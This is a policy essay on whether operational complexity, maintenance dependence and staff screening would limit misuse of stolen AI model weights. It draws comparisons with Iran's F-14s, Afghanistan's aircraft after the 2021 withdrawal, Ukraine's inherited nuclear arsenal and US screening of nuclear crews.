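# Do operational complexity and staff screening protect AI model weights from misuse?

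## How theft becomes misuse, and three things that can stop it

Model weights are the learned numbers that hold an artificial intelligence (AI) model's abilities. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model, so the weights of a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability available at the time) are worth stealing. Some other dangerous systems are hard to use even after a theft; a stolen fighter jet, for example, is of little use without mechanics. If a stolen AI model can be used without engineers, preventing misuse depends more on keeping thieves out and on the people already inside the organization.

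There is little direct evidence about stolen model weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Two years earlier, *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), had counted at least one leading model, arguably two, that leaked and could not be recovered. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the great majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so we can infer little about the most capable thieves from the lack of a confirmed theft. Most of what we can learn about how stolen weapons and tools are used therefore comes from other fields, where the record is longer.

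### Holding the weights and using the service

The models are neural networks, programs in which many simple calculating units pass numbers to one another through layers. Each weight sets the strength of a connection between units. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights, using very large amounts of data, until the outputs are good. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference. RAND singled out the weights for protection because they combine everything expensive about a model: computing power, data and improvements in method. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

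Most users never hold a model's weights. They reach the model through an application or a programming interface, and it runs on the developer's computers. The developer can therefore refuse a request, watch for patterns of abuse, close an account, and fix a fault for every user at once. If the developer publishes the weights for download, making the model "open-weight", it has none of these controls over the downloaded copies, because they run on the holders' own machines.

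A stolen model still tends to refuse harmful requests, because training builds that behaviour into the weights. This protection is weak because whoever holds the weights can remove it by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on chosen examples. Bengio and colleagues describe safeguards on open-weight models as much easier to remove than those on closed ones. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is a sturdier protection, because the model never learns that material. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which such filtering resisted hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities.

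Someone who steals closed weights is in roughly the same position as someone who has just downloaded open weights, but theft is worse for two reasons. Closed models are more capable on average. And the developer of an open-weight model has had the chance to test it and decide that release is acceptable, whereas a thief can take a model that its developer decided not to release.

### Five stages, three barriers

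Between the wish to steal and the harm done lie five stages. The table sets them out for an aircraft and for a model.

| Stage | Fighter aircraft | Model weights | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining access | Getting onto the base or into the squadron | Getting a job, a login or a way through a software flaw | Personnel screening, along with ordinary security |
| Taking the thing | Flying or hauling it away | Copying the file out of the network | Guards, locks, limits on copying |
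| Making it work | Pilot, ground crew, fuel, munitions | Computers for inference, the model's architecture, software to run it | Operational complexity |
| Keeping it working | Spare parts and overhauls | Continued use of computers and power | Maintenance dependence |
| Causing harm | Attacking a target | Using the model's output in an attack, a fraud or a weapons project | The target's own defences |

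Personnel screening, or vetting, means checking a person's identity, history, loyalties and reliability, both before they get access and for as long as they have it. It is meant to address insiders, who are people with authorised access who use it, knowingly or not, to cause harm. It cannot stop a stranger who breaks in through unpatched software. RAND listed 38 methods of attacking weights in nine categories, and only one category, human intelligence, is about targeting people, through means such as bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate. Insiders matter more than that count suggests, because the experts RAND consulted agreed that many of the other categories also involve insider threats.

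Operational complexity is the equipment, organisation and skill needed to operate a system once someone has it. Part of the skill is usually tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and from colleagues because written instructions do not convey it. The comparison depends mainly on how much of this barrier a model presents, and RAND judged in 2024 that it presents very little. RAND named only two prerequisites for using a model without restriction or monitoring: the computing power for inference and the model's architecture, which is the structure into which the weights fit. A thief might even infer the architecture from the weights.

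In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue that a stolen weights file gives its holder "immediate, deployable capability", whereas a stolen training method has value only for someone with the computers, data and engineering talent to carry it out. On this view, engineers are indispensable for building a frontier model but much less important for running one. These are expert judgements about what a thief would need, and neither RAND team observed anyone trying to run a stolen frontier model. The word "immediate" also understates the need for computers, which the earlier study counted as a prerequisite.

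Maintenance dependence is a system's need for parts, service or supplies that only its maker or a few others can provide. Unlike most protections, it lets the owner act after the theft, by refusing to supply these. It works slowly, so an aircraft may fly well when stolen but be unusable some years later.

Harm requires all five stages, so a barrier at any one of them is enough if it holds. But the same person does not have to complete every stage. Someone who can gain access to a system but cannot operate it may hand it to someone who can, in which case complexity prevents misuse only to the extent that such a partner is hard to find. Causing harm can also be difficult for reasons unrelated to the model. Even with a good plan, making a physical weapon requires materials and someone with the practical skill to build it, while a cyberattack may require little beyond the computer running the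 model.

### How a file differs from a machine

When a machine is stolen, the owner can see that it is gone. They know roughly what was taken and when, and can change codes, warn allies and stop the supply of parts. Weights can be stolen by copying, which leaves the owner's version in place and the service running as before, so the owner won't know about the theft unless somebody notices the copying in the network logs. RAND observed that most intrusions by advanced attackers, including state actors, persist for years before discovery. Any protection that depends on the owner's response to a theft is therefore weaker for weights, because the response may start very late or never.

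Unlike someone who steals an aircraft, a thief can give a weights file to a thousand others and still have it. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites can take down an open-weight model, which deters many casual users, but nobody can recall the copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere. Operational complexity therefore has to stop every holder of a copy, including the most skilled, and one holder who works out how to run the model can pass on the solution with the file. Copying the file costs almost nothing, but each copy in use needs its own computers, so the available hardware limits how many can run at once.

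Model weights also don't wear out, so a model that works today will give the same quality of output in ten years if there is still a machine to run it on. The hardware does wear out, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the making of the most advanced chips. A thief may therefore still need suppliers to maintain or replace the computers, though how much that matters depends on whether the thief must own them or can rent them. The thief also gets no fixes or improvements from the developer, and newer models will overtake the stolen one. It keeps all its abilities but loses some of its advantage over rivals and defenders.

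### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Much of the thinking about dangerous AI borrows from nuclear weapons, but whether it should is disputed. Leading machine-learning scientists signed a letter that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, Elon Musk has called AI the greater danger of the two, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have also looked to the agency as a model, and The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Altman urged rival countries to cooperate on AI. The best argument for the comparison is that a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, an advanced model needs advanced chips, and few states control the supply of either. Klyman and Piliero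 (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept this similarity but think the differences matter more: private firms in many countries develop AI, no technical line separates its peaceful uses from its harmful ones, and software spreads in a way that reactors and centrifuges cannot. The AI Frontiers guest commentary *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) denies that chips are truly equivalent to plutonium, citing large-scale smuggling and gains in efficiency, and adds that even one old bomb transforms a state's position, while the value of AI rises gradually. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, also argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. These critics are more convincing on treaties and the spread of technology between states than on the narrower question of custody. Because files are easy to copy, there is little reason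 to hope that stolen weights will stay in one place, but we can still learn from how armed forces choose the people who may go near a warhead. Klyman and Piliero themselves see a useful precedent in the permissive action link, a cryptographic lock that restricts the use of a weapon, and they quote the former US security official Jason Matheny, who wants an equivalent for AI.

### Which thief, and for how long

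Whether a barrier works depends on who the thief is. OpenAI, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026), describes its security programme as a defence against insiders, cybercriminals and nation states. Rival companies also belong on the list, since they may want the model for commercial reasons and may have the staff to exploit it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues roughly estimate the resources of such attackers, using classes that RAND drew up in 2024. A serious criminal group has about ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million. Organisations that practise industrial espionage are in the same class, so this is roughly what a company could hire. A leading state's standard operation has about a hundred people, a year and $10 million, while its highest-priority operations have about a thousand people, several years and $1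 billion. A lone insider has far less money and expertise than the criminal group but is in the same class, because insiders start with access that the others must gain.

These sums cover the break-in but not the use of the stolen weights, for which thieves rank differently in capability. A lone insider may have access on the first day of work but no computers on which to run the weights. A criminal group has money and some technical skill but must find hardware without drawing attention. An established company may already have the engineers and machines, but it risks its reputation and a lawsuit, so it has reason to hide the theft or avoid it. A state can supply nearly everything, and its main difficulty is getting in. Screening and complexity therefore affect different thieves, and the hardest case for the two combined is an insider who works for a state, because the insider provides access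 and the state provides the resources to use the weights.

RAND's estimates of feasibility refer to a single operation, and it cautions that the chance of at least one success rises with repetition. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A defence that stops 95 per cent of attempts would have about a 64 per cent chance of failing at least once in twenty tries. This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn and defenders fix weaknesses. One failure to protect weights may be enough to supply everybody with them, whereas one failure to protect an aircraft means the loss of only that aircraft.

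Few barriers stop a threat completely, but many are worth having for the time they gain. The commentary in AI Frontiers makes this case for export controls, which give a country time before competitors catch up, and it focuses on how to use that time. For stolen weights, the useful delay can be measured by how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Bengio and colleagues, using data from the research group Epoch AI, put the gap between the best of each at about a year in 2025. If that gap persisted, a thief delayed by a year would end up with a model no better than one he could download for free. The danger would remain, since everyone else could download it too, but defenders would have had a year to repair software, watch for particular kinds of attack and restrict access to dangerous materials. They would do some of that work anyway, but the rest depends on their knowing that a theft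 has taken place.

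## Iran's F-14s and Afghanistan's Black Hawks: aircraft without their maintainers

When an aircraft depends on its supplier for maintenance, the supplier keeps some power over it even after it falls into the wrong hands. The Iranian and Afghan air forces show how much. Iran bought F-14 fighters from the United States and kept them after its 1979 revolution, when American support stopped. In 2021, most of the contractors who maintained Afghanistan's American-supplied fleet left, and a few months later the Taliban took over the aircraft that remained in the country.

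In both countries, the aircraft ended up with a government that the United States had never meant to arm. This resembles the outcome of a theft, although nobody stole them in the ordinary sense, and the new holders had advantages that most thieves would lack. Iran's new government inherited an air base, trained crews and a whole fleet to take parts from, and the Taliban could hire people who had served in the old air force. Someone who stole a single aircraft would probably have more trouble keeping it flying, so these cases may understate how hard it would be for a thief.

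### Iran after 1979

Iran ordered 80 F-14 Tomcats in 1974 in a deal worth about $2 billion. According to Trench Art's *Iran Worked Hard to Keep Its F-14s*, 79 of them arrived before the revolution, and the US Navy took the last one for testing. Iran also ordered Phoenix missiles, the F-14's long-range weapon, and had 284 of them by late 1978. Air & Space Magazine's *Persian Cats* puts the full order at 633. The United States was the only other country that flew the F-14, so Iran could not turn to a third country's air force for parts.

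After the revolution the United States imposed an arms embargo, which cut off parts and missiles, and the American technicians went home. Before leaving, technicians from Hughes, which made the F-14's Phoenix missiles, sabotaged 16 of them. Many Iranian technicians left with the Americans, a former F-14 pilot told Air & Space, and the new government jailed or murdered some of those who stayed. Twenty-seven F-14 pilots also left the country, 15 of them still in training.

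Iran did keep many of the crews trained before the break. Air & Space estimates that 120 pilots and radar officers in total had qualified by then, while *A Brief Overview of the F-14A Tomcat in Iranian Service* gives more than 120 pilots and another 80 radar officers. When border clashes with Iraq began in September 1980, most of the 77 surviving F-14s could not fly or had radars that did not work. Within days Iran had returned about a dozen to service, and on 7 September one shot down an Iraqi helicopter.

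Estimates for the years after the war come from The National Interest's *What Do Iran and Top Gun Have in Common?*, written after the US Navy had retired the F-14, and Jalopnik's *Iran Was The Last Country Flying The F-14 Tomcat, Here's Why*. All the figures below come from magazines and websites, and some are probably based on former pilots' memories. According to Air & Space, people repeatedly tampered with the Iranian air force's records, so the table is better evidence of a trend than of the number in any one year.

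| Date | F-14s in Iran | Able to fly or fight | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 79 delivered | No estimate | Trench Art |
| September 1980 | 77 | About 12 | Air & Space Magazine |
| Early in the war | No estimate | About 60 (Iran's target) | Air & Space Magazine |
| 1984 | No estimate | 40 | Air & Space Magazine |
| 1986 | No estimate | 25 | Air & Space Magazine |
| After the US retirement | 40 to 43 | About 20 | The National Interest |
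| Early 2024 | Up to 10 | Unknown | Jalopnik |

Combat explains only a small part of the decline. The National Interest's *The F-14 Tomcat is the Backbone of the Iranian Air Force* estimates wartime losses at eight aircraft, while the magazine's other article estimates 12 to 16. If the figures are roughly right, the number of usable F-14s fell quickly in the mid-1980s and then hardly changed for about twenty years. Israeli drones destroyed two more in June 2025.

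Iran kept its F-14s flying partly by taking parts from some aircraft to repair others. Iranian workshops copied parts, and agents smuggled in what the workshops could not make; The National Interest's *Is Iran the World's Biggest F-14 Tomcat Fan?* mentions that US federal agents arrested an Iranian-American in 1988. The US government also undermined its own embargo by selling F-14 parts to Iran in the Iran-Contra affair, a secret arms deal of the 1980s. For a time, dealers could also buy surplus parts directly from the government and resell them to Iran. The United States shredded many of its old F-14s to keep the parts out of Iranian hands, but only after the US Navy retired the type in 2006, 27 years after the revolution. An Iranian officer told Air & Space that Iran later repaired all 16 sabotaged missiles with parts stolen from the US Navy.

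Air & Space blames intensive flying and a lack of qualified mechanics for holding the fleet back during the war, and rejects the common view that Iran ran short of spare parts in those years. The explanations overlap, since a good mechanic can repair a part that a poor one would have to replace. But if the main shortage was of mechanics, the arrests and departures of 1979 may have hurt Iran as much as the embargo did, and a supplier that withholds only parts should expect a weaker effect.

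The F-14s that still flew were valuable. Claims of Iraqi aircraft they shot down range from over 100, in Task & Purpose, to 160, in The National Interest, though nobody can verify them. Iran used the fighters sparingly, mainly to guard important sites such as the oil terminal at Khark Island, and one or two could make an Iraqi formation turn back. Ronald Bergquist, a retired US Air Force colonel who wrote a study of the air war, explained that neither side could count on replacing its losses, so both held their fighters back as a deterrent. The missiles were a weaker point than the airframes. Iran stopped using the Phoenix, the F-14's main weapon, in 1986, seven years after the American technicians left, because it had run out of the missile's small thermal batteries.

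### Afghanistan in 2021

The Afghan case is much better documented, because the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), a US oversight body, examined the air force while it was still flying. The United States had spent $8.5 billion since 2010 building up Afghan air power. SIGAR's *Afghan Air Forces* (2022), the public version of a classified audit from a year earlier, found that contractors still did most of the maintenance on most types of aircraft. Their support cost over $700 million in fiscal year 2020.

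The table shows the contractors' share of the work in 2020 and the number of contracted mechanics in Afghanistan just before and during the American withdrawal. The staffing figures come from SIGAR (2021), the July quarterly report to Congress.

| Aircraft | Contractors' share of maintenance, 2020 | Contracted mechanics, April 2021 | Contracted mechanics, June 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UH-60 Black Hawk (transport helicopter) | 100% | 198 | 56 |
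| MD-530 (light attack helicopter) | 70% or more | 106 | 26 |
| A-29 (light attack plane) | 70% or more | 39 | 3 |
| C-130 (large transport plane) | 70% to 100% | 25 | 4 |
| C-208 and AC-208 (light transport and its armed version) | 60% | 41 | 12 |
| Mi-17 (Soviet-designed helicopter) | 5% | No figure | 66 |

The range for the C-130 comes from two official statements. According to the audit, Afghan mechanics did up to 30 per cent of the work, but John Sopko, the Special Inspector General, told Congress that contractors did all of it, as Task & Purpose reported.

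This dependence resulted partly from how the United States had built the force. The Defense Department's inspector general had found that the contracts had no plan or timetable for handing the work over to Afghans, according to Air Force Times' *Afghan Air Force must start maintaining its own aircraft, report says* (2018). By May 2020, training programmes had produced 509 pilots but only 151 mechanics. In 2017, NATO advisers expected Afghans to maintain the familiar Mi-17 helicopter entirely by themselves within two years. But the United States was already replacing it with the more complex Black Hawk, partly because of tensions with Russia and the difficulty of getting Russian parts. SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) found that the switch delayed expected self-sufficiency until at least 2030.

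In January 2021 the NATO command that advised the Afghan air force estimated that, without contractors, none of its aircraft types would stay combat effective for more than a few months. How long each type lasted would depend on the stock of parts, the Afghan mechanics' skill with it and when the contractors left. An official close to President Ashraf Ghani told SIGAR that Ghani realised only in the final months how much his forces depended on the United States. The withdrawal went ahead and included contractors. VOA (2021) reported that nearly 17,000 Defense Department contractors would leave Afghanistan, and that nobody knew who, if anyone, would take over their work.

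Between April and June the number of contracted mechanics, excluding those who worked on the Mi-17, fell from 409 to 101. The share of Black Hawks ready to fly fell too, from 77 per cent in April and May to 39 per cent in June. Sami Sadat, a former Afghan general, later told SIGAR that 60 per cent of the Black Hawks stopped flying within months, and that every aircraft with battle damage or a need for maintenance stayed on the ground. Sadat had reason to blame the Americans for a defeat in which he had commanded troops, but his figure agrees with the official one for June.

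The contractors' departure was not the only cause. A Taliban offensive was under way in the same weeks, and the air force was flying every type of aircraft at least 25 per cent past its recommended maintenance intervals. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Set Up Afghans for Failure* describes how, as some aircraft stopped flying, crews flew the others harder, which wore them out sooner. On paper, the AC-208 fleet had more certified Afghan mechanics than it needed at every skill level, yet its readiness fell from 93 to 63 per cent in June. Either the certificates overstated what the mechanics could do, or combat and a shortage of parts caused the drop. Readiness fell further in the Black Hawk fleet, which had no Afghan mechanics at the two higher skill levels.

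Some Afghans responded by taking on more of the work themselves. The advisers reported that air force staff signed for and took responsibility for equipment and came to work and classes more often, and that this delayed the predicted decline. The government fell in August, so it is unknown how long the fleet could have lasted. SIGAR also attributes the government's collapse to low morale, the loss of American air strikes and political interference in the army, so the grounded helicopters were one cause among several.

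### What the Taliban have flown

By February 2023 the Taliban had flown Mi-17s over a military parade, and SIGAR had seen an unconfirmed report of air strikes on resistance fighters in Panjshir. One senior Taliban leader claimed that the Taliban had repaired half of the aircraft that American troops disabled at Kabul airport, but another official mentioned only six Black Hawks. The commander of the Taliban air force and some former Afghan airmen said that about 4,300 people had joined the new force, including 33 pilots. If that number is accurate, it would be about half of the old air force.

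The Taliban displayed the Mi-17, the one type that Afghan mechanics had largely maintained themselves, which is consistent with the maintenance figures. The evidence is thin, though, since a parade requires only one successful flight. The Taliban also gained skilled staff without having to train them. Pilots who worked for the Taliban reportedly said that they needed jobs and that no employer in Afghanistan was more reliable. SIGAR thought that former staff might maintain the aircraft too, willingly or under pressure, but that parts and fuel would be hard to get. So the Taliban still had access to some skilled people after the foreign contractors left, and their lasting difficulty was more likely to be getting supplies.

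### How a refusal to supply works

Flying wears out parts, so the holder continually needs parts and mechanics. If the supplier refuses to provide them, the holder must rely on a stock made up of spare parts, the unused life of parts already fitted, and other aircraft that mechanics can take apart. In a simple case, a stock good for *H* hours of flying lasts *H*/*h* months if the fleet flies *h* hours a month. The holder can make the stock last longer by flying less, or add to it by smuggling or copying parts.

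Iran was able to do all of this because an F-14 that stayed on the ground most of the time still worried Iraqi pilots. The Afghan air force could not cut its flying while the Taliban were attacking. It flew 11,346 hours between April and June 2021, slightly more than in the previous three months, although it had lost three quarters of its contracted mechanics by the end of June. After the refusal, the holder has to choose between using the aircraft now and still having it later.

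A supplier can do this without recovering the aircraft or knowing where it is. If it sells only to customers it has checked, it does not even need to know about a theft, because the thief will not be on its list. This barrier is weaker when sellers do not ask who the final buyer is, as when Iran bought American surplus through dealers.

Who controls the supply of parts and maintenance matters more than dependence itself. Pentagon officials pointed out that the US military also relies on contractors to maintain its aircraft. SIGAR called this a faulty comparison because American forces rely on American companies, whereas the Afghans relied on foreign ones whose government could order them home. StrategyPage's *Iran's Ramshackle Air Force* (2006) explains that so many countries flew Iran's other American fighters, the F-4 and the F-5, that Iran could always find somebody with parts to sell.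 An embargo on those parts had to hold in dozens of countries, while the F-14 embargo only had to hold in the United States.

This power can also deter friendly buyers. The Danish politician Rasmus Jarlov, quoted in National Security Journal, argued that the United States could disable Denmark's fighters simply by stopping the supply of parts, and that buying American weapons was therefore a security risk. If enough customers agree and buy elsewhere, the supplier will be able to disable fewer aircraft.

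### Where it fails

A determined state can work around the loss of maintainers for a long time. Iran had oil money, workshops and a reason to fight, and some 45 years after the revolution it may still have had ten F-14s. But it lost most of the fleet and, eventually, the use of its best missile. A criminal group would probably fail sooner, because it would have far less money and fewer mechanics. It would also need much less than an air force does.

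Withholding parts and maintenance does almost nothing to stop someone who needs an aircraft only once. In August 2021, as the Taliban overran northern Afghanistan, Afghan pilots flew several aircraft to central Asia, weeks after most of the contractors had left. A former pilot told SIGAR that at least four A-29s crashed on the way out, after enemy fire or maintenance problems. That risk might be acceptable to a thief planning a single attack. The same would be true of a stolen nuclear warhead, which needs upkeep but has to work only once.

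Maintenance dependence therefore protects against misuse only if the thief needs maintenance again before finishing what they set out to do, the supplier can refuse to provide it, and the thief cannot turn to a stockpile, a substitute or another seller. A file of model weights does not wear out, so the most likely recurring need is for computers to run it. Protection then depends partly on whether the suppliers of those computers can tell a thief from an ordinary customer.

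## Nuclear weapons: Ukraine's inherited arsenal and the screening of American crews

Many nuclear weapons have a lock that keeps them from arming without a code, so a thief would need the code as well as the weapon and a trained crew. Ukraine is the best-known example of a state that held such weapons without the codes. It inherited one of the world's largest nuclear arsenals when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, but Moscow kept control of the weapons. The United States also uses coded locks, and since the early 1960s it has screened and monitored the people who work with its nuclear weapons. The results of that programme are some of the best evidence on how well an organisation can judge its own staff.

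### What Ukraine inherited

Budjeryn's *Proliferation and Succession* (2022) puts the Soviet arsenal at about 29,000 nuclear weapons, spread across Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Ukraine's share included 176 intercontinental missiles and 44 long-range bombers. The missiles alone carried 1,240 warheads, with six on each of 130 SS-19s and ten on each of 46 SS-24s.

Estimates of the number of warheads differ. Time reported 1,650 while the weapons were still in Ukraine. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Ukraine* gives more than 1,700, and UNITED24 Media's *A Timeline of How Ukraine Gave Up Its Nuclear Arsenal for Peace* gives about 1,900. There is little dispute about the missiles, so the difference probably comes from how each source counts the bombs and cruise missiles for the aircraft.

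Ukraine promised in 1990, before independence, not to accept, produce or acquire nuclear weapons. On 30 December 1991, the former Soviet republics signed the Minsk Agreement, which put the Russian government in charge of all the Soviet nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ukraine, Nuclear Weapons, and Security Assurances at a Glance*. Russia also controlled the launch sequence, so a crew in Ukraine could not simply fire a missile on orders from Kyiv.

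### What a coded lock does

The American version of the lock is the permissive action link, a device that prevents a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. It is one of the measures that American officials call "use control". *Nuclear Weapons Surety* (1989), an annual report to the president by the Departments of Defense and Energy, defines these as measures that allow authorised use while "precluding or delaying" an unauthorised nuclear detonation. So even under the official definition, a lock may only delay such a detonation. In 1988 the United States was still fitting some of its older bombs with a newer type of link.

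The lock does not stop anyone from carrying the weapon away or taking it apart for the uranium or plutonium inside. Somebody also has to look after its codes, and the US military puts the people who handle them in its most sensitive category of nuclear staff. The lock therefore reduces the number of people who could misuse a weapon, but it makes the remaining few more important.

An ordinary file of model weights has no such lock, although a developer can try to add one by encrypting the weights so that they run only on approved hardware.

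### Custody without control

Within about two years, Ukraine first had nuclear weapons on its territory without commanding the troops who guarded them, then commanded those troops without being able to fire the weapons.

In the first months of independence, some military units in Ukraine still answered to Moscow. Ukraine also had shorter-range, tactical nuclear weapons at the time. *‘The Russians Worked Fast’* reports that soldiers sent these to Russia because their officers told them their leaders had agreed to it. By mid-1993, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, many of the missile units had taken Ukrainian military oaths, including units with physical custody of warheads. Ukraine now had custody of the strategic weapons in a meaningful sense, but Moscow still had operational control.

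The Soviet Union chose its nuclear crews partly for loyalty. Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, reported that recruits needed "sound" political backgrounds and that Russians, barely half of the population, held most of the sensitive posts. Screening for loyalty to a particular state could not settle whom the crews would obey after that state disappeared.

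### Could Ukraine have broken the locks?

Ukraine at first announced that it intended to gain operational control of the strategic weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Senior Russian officers gave the most specific estimate of how long this would have taken. They told Time that Ukraine was trying hard to break the codes and would need six months to a year. They were most worried about the roughly 500 cruise missiles and bombs meant for aircraft. The officers had a motive to exaggerate, since an alarming estimate would increase foreign pressure on Ukraine to give the weapons up, but they may also have known more than anyone else about how the codes worked.

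Later writers are less precise. The Belfer Center concludes that Ukraine lacked key elements of a nuclear weapons programme but had the scientists and technology to develop them "in a relatively short time". War on the Rocks' *Denuclearization Again?* argues that Ukraine could have taken direct control of parts of the arsenal. Unlike most thieves of a weapon, Ukraine could call on people who had designed it. The Yuzhmash factory in Dnipropetrovsk had built the SS-24s, and Khartron, a company in Kharkiv, had designed the guidance and targeting systems for the SS-19s.

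On the other side, *Nuclear Weapons and Ukraine* rejects the common claim that Ukraine gave up a nuclear arsenal, arguing that Ukraine was never a nuclear power. The Washington Times (2023), introducing an interview with Budjeryn, also stresses that Ukraine never had independent command of the weapons. These claims are about what Ukraine had, while the optimists' claim is about what it could have acquired, so both can be true. The two sides disagree about how much more work Ukraine would have needed to do after breaking a code to have a force it could rely on. The outcome can't settle this, because Ukraine gave up the weapons before it had visibly succeeded or failed.

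Ukraine also depended on Russia for upkeep. Russian engineers had done routine maintenance on both types of missile until Ukraine stopped allowing it, Time reported, and the Russians then feared the missiles were deteriorating. Yuzhmash could have maintained the SS-24s, but they were only about a quarter of the missiles. The warheads were probably harder to maintain. American crews have to replace limited-life warhead parts, and if Soviet warheads needed similar care, Ukraine would have had to make the parts itself or buy them from Russia, the country it was trying to deter. Ukraine also lacked parts of the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of plants that produces material for new warheads.

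Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give up the weapons in return for security assurances, and by 1996 it had transferred all the warheads to Russia, according to NTI. The transfer ended about four years after the Minsk Agreement, far longer than the Russian officers thought Ukraine would need to gain control of the weapons. If their estimate was roughly right, the codes alone do not explain why Ukraine never did. Politics mattered at least as much. Budjeryn found that most Ukrainian political and military leaders thought keeping the weapons might be more dangerous than it was worth. Lawfare's *Ukraine's Nuclear Moment* explains that some Ukrainians had also wanted them gone because the country could not be fully sovereign while it hosted weapons that Moscow commanded.

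The case is therefore better evidence that a lock can delay a state than that it can stop one. A criminal group without missile factories would presumably have needed much longer, if it succeeded at all. The delay was useful because Russia and the other governments knew where the weapons were and who held them, and could use the time to negotiate.

### How the United States screens its nuclear crews

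The Personnel Reliability Program covers people with access to nuclear weapons or to the systems that control them. The Department of Defense's manual, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, last amended in 2022), sets the current rules and sorts jobs into two categories. People in "critical" positions have access and enough technical knowledge to tamper with a weapon undetected, can help to launch one, or handle codes. People in "controlled" positions have access without that knowledge, or are armed guards. The program does not cover clerks and cooks without access.

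A candidate goes through several checks before starting work:

- **Background investigation.** Critical positions require eligibility for a Top Secret clearance, and controlled positions require eligibility for a Secret one. Investigators repeat the check every five years, and some people in command and control must also take random polygraph tests.
- **Medical and psychological review.** Medical staff read the candidate's health records, including mental health records. They examine the candidate if the records are inadequate, and consult a mental health specialist if they see a reason to.
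- **Personnel file, drug test and interview.** The certifying official, usually someone in the candidate's chain of command, reads the file, interviews the candidate in person and decides whether to accept them.

The official must then monitor members' behaviour on and off duty, a process called continuous evaluation. Members agree to let officials check their medical, police, employment and credit records, and they must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. An official who has doubts about someone can suspend them for up to three months at first, and for up to a year in all. If the official decides that the person no longer meets the standard, a more senior officer reviews the decision and the removal goes on the person's permanent record.

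Officials have a lot of discretion, but some findings lead to automatic removal. These include severe substance use disorder, dealing in illegal drugs, loss of a security clearance, and any past use of a drug that could cause flashbacks. ClearanceJobs (2025), a site for people with security clearances, still listed these grounds in September 2025.

### The two-person rule

The two-person rule requires two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or its critical controls. Each must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The rule protects against a single insider whom screening has missed, because that insider would have to deceive or recruit the second person.

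A two-person rule works only if the second person is competent and independent. The Department of Defense does not allow two people with interim certification, whose background investigations are unfinished, to form a team. It also treats visitors as having no access if certified staff who could detect an unauthorised act are watching them. A companion who does not understand the work would provide much less protection, as would an engineer who had to approve a colleague's requests to copy files but routinely clicked "approve" without reading them.

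### How many people the programme removed

Abrams collected the Pentagon's figures for 1975 to 1990. The table gives a selection of them.

| Year | People in the programme | Removed during the year | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1981 | 109,025 | 5,235 | 4.8% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
| 1984 | 103,832 | 3,766 | 3.6% |
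| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

Over the sixteen years the programme removed 66,133 people. Drug abuse was the most common reason, at 30 per cent. Mental, physical or character traits that suggested unreliability accounted for 20 per cent, courts martial and similar misconduct for 16 per cent, poor attitude for 15 per cent, alcohol for 11 per cent and negligence for 8 per cent.

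The programme shrank partly because the United States had fewer weapons and storage sites, and partly because automated security systems replaced some guards. It is less clear why the removal rate fell, since recruits may have been better or supervision laxer. Abrams thinks the main cause was the drug testing and "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981. Removals for drugs fell considerably afterwards, while removals for alcohol rose.

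Everyone counted in these figures had already passed the initial checks. An employer that checked people only at hiring would have kept them in place unless it happened to learn of their problems some other way. This is the best argument for continuous evaluation, because a background investigation cannot find drinking, debt or illness that begins after someone is hired. The Department of Energy, which builds the weapons, also requires continuous evaluation in its *Human Reliability Program*.

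The figures are weaker evidence that the programme catches thieves. None of the six grounds for removal in those years was disloyalty, debt or contact with a foreign government. The background investigation may have caught some of these problems earlier, but a spy who stayed sober, came to work on time and seemed in good spirits would have given a supervisor little reason for concern. The current manual does include debt and unexplained wealth.

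The 1990 figure does not justify Abrams's inference that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time. Many of those removed had a poor attitude or a conviction, which does not make them unstable, and the number removed depends on how hard supervisors look. The number of unsuitable people who went unnoticed could be much larger or smaller than 1,900.

### What colleagues did not report

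The programme depends on colleagues, because they see things that officials don't. Its worst failures have involved people who knew about a problem and said nothing.

Several deaths in 1989 and early 1990 were connected with the Bangor submarine base in Washington state, where 1,024 members of the programme handled about 1,700 nuclear weapons. A Marine shot himself in a guard tower. A missile technician murdered an elderly couple, and another shot three people dead before killing himself. A former submarine officer was arrested after two people were stabbed to death. All four men had been certified, and a review of the first technician's records found no fault with his screening.

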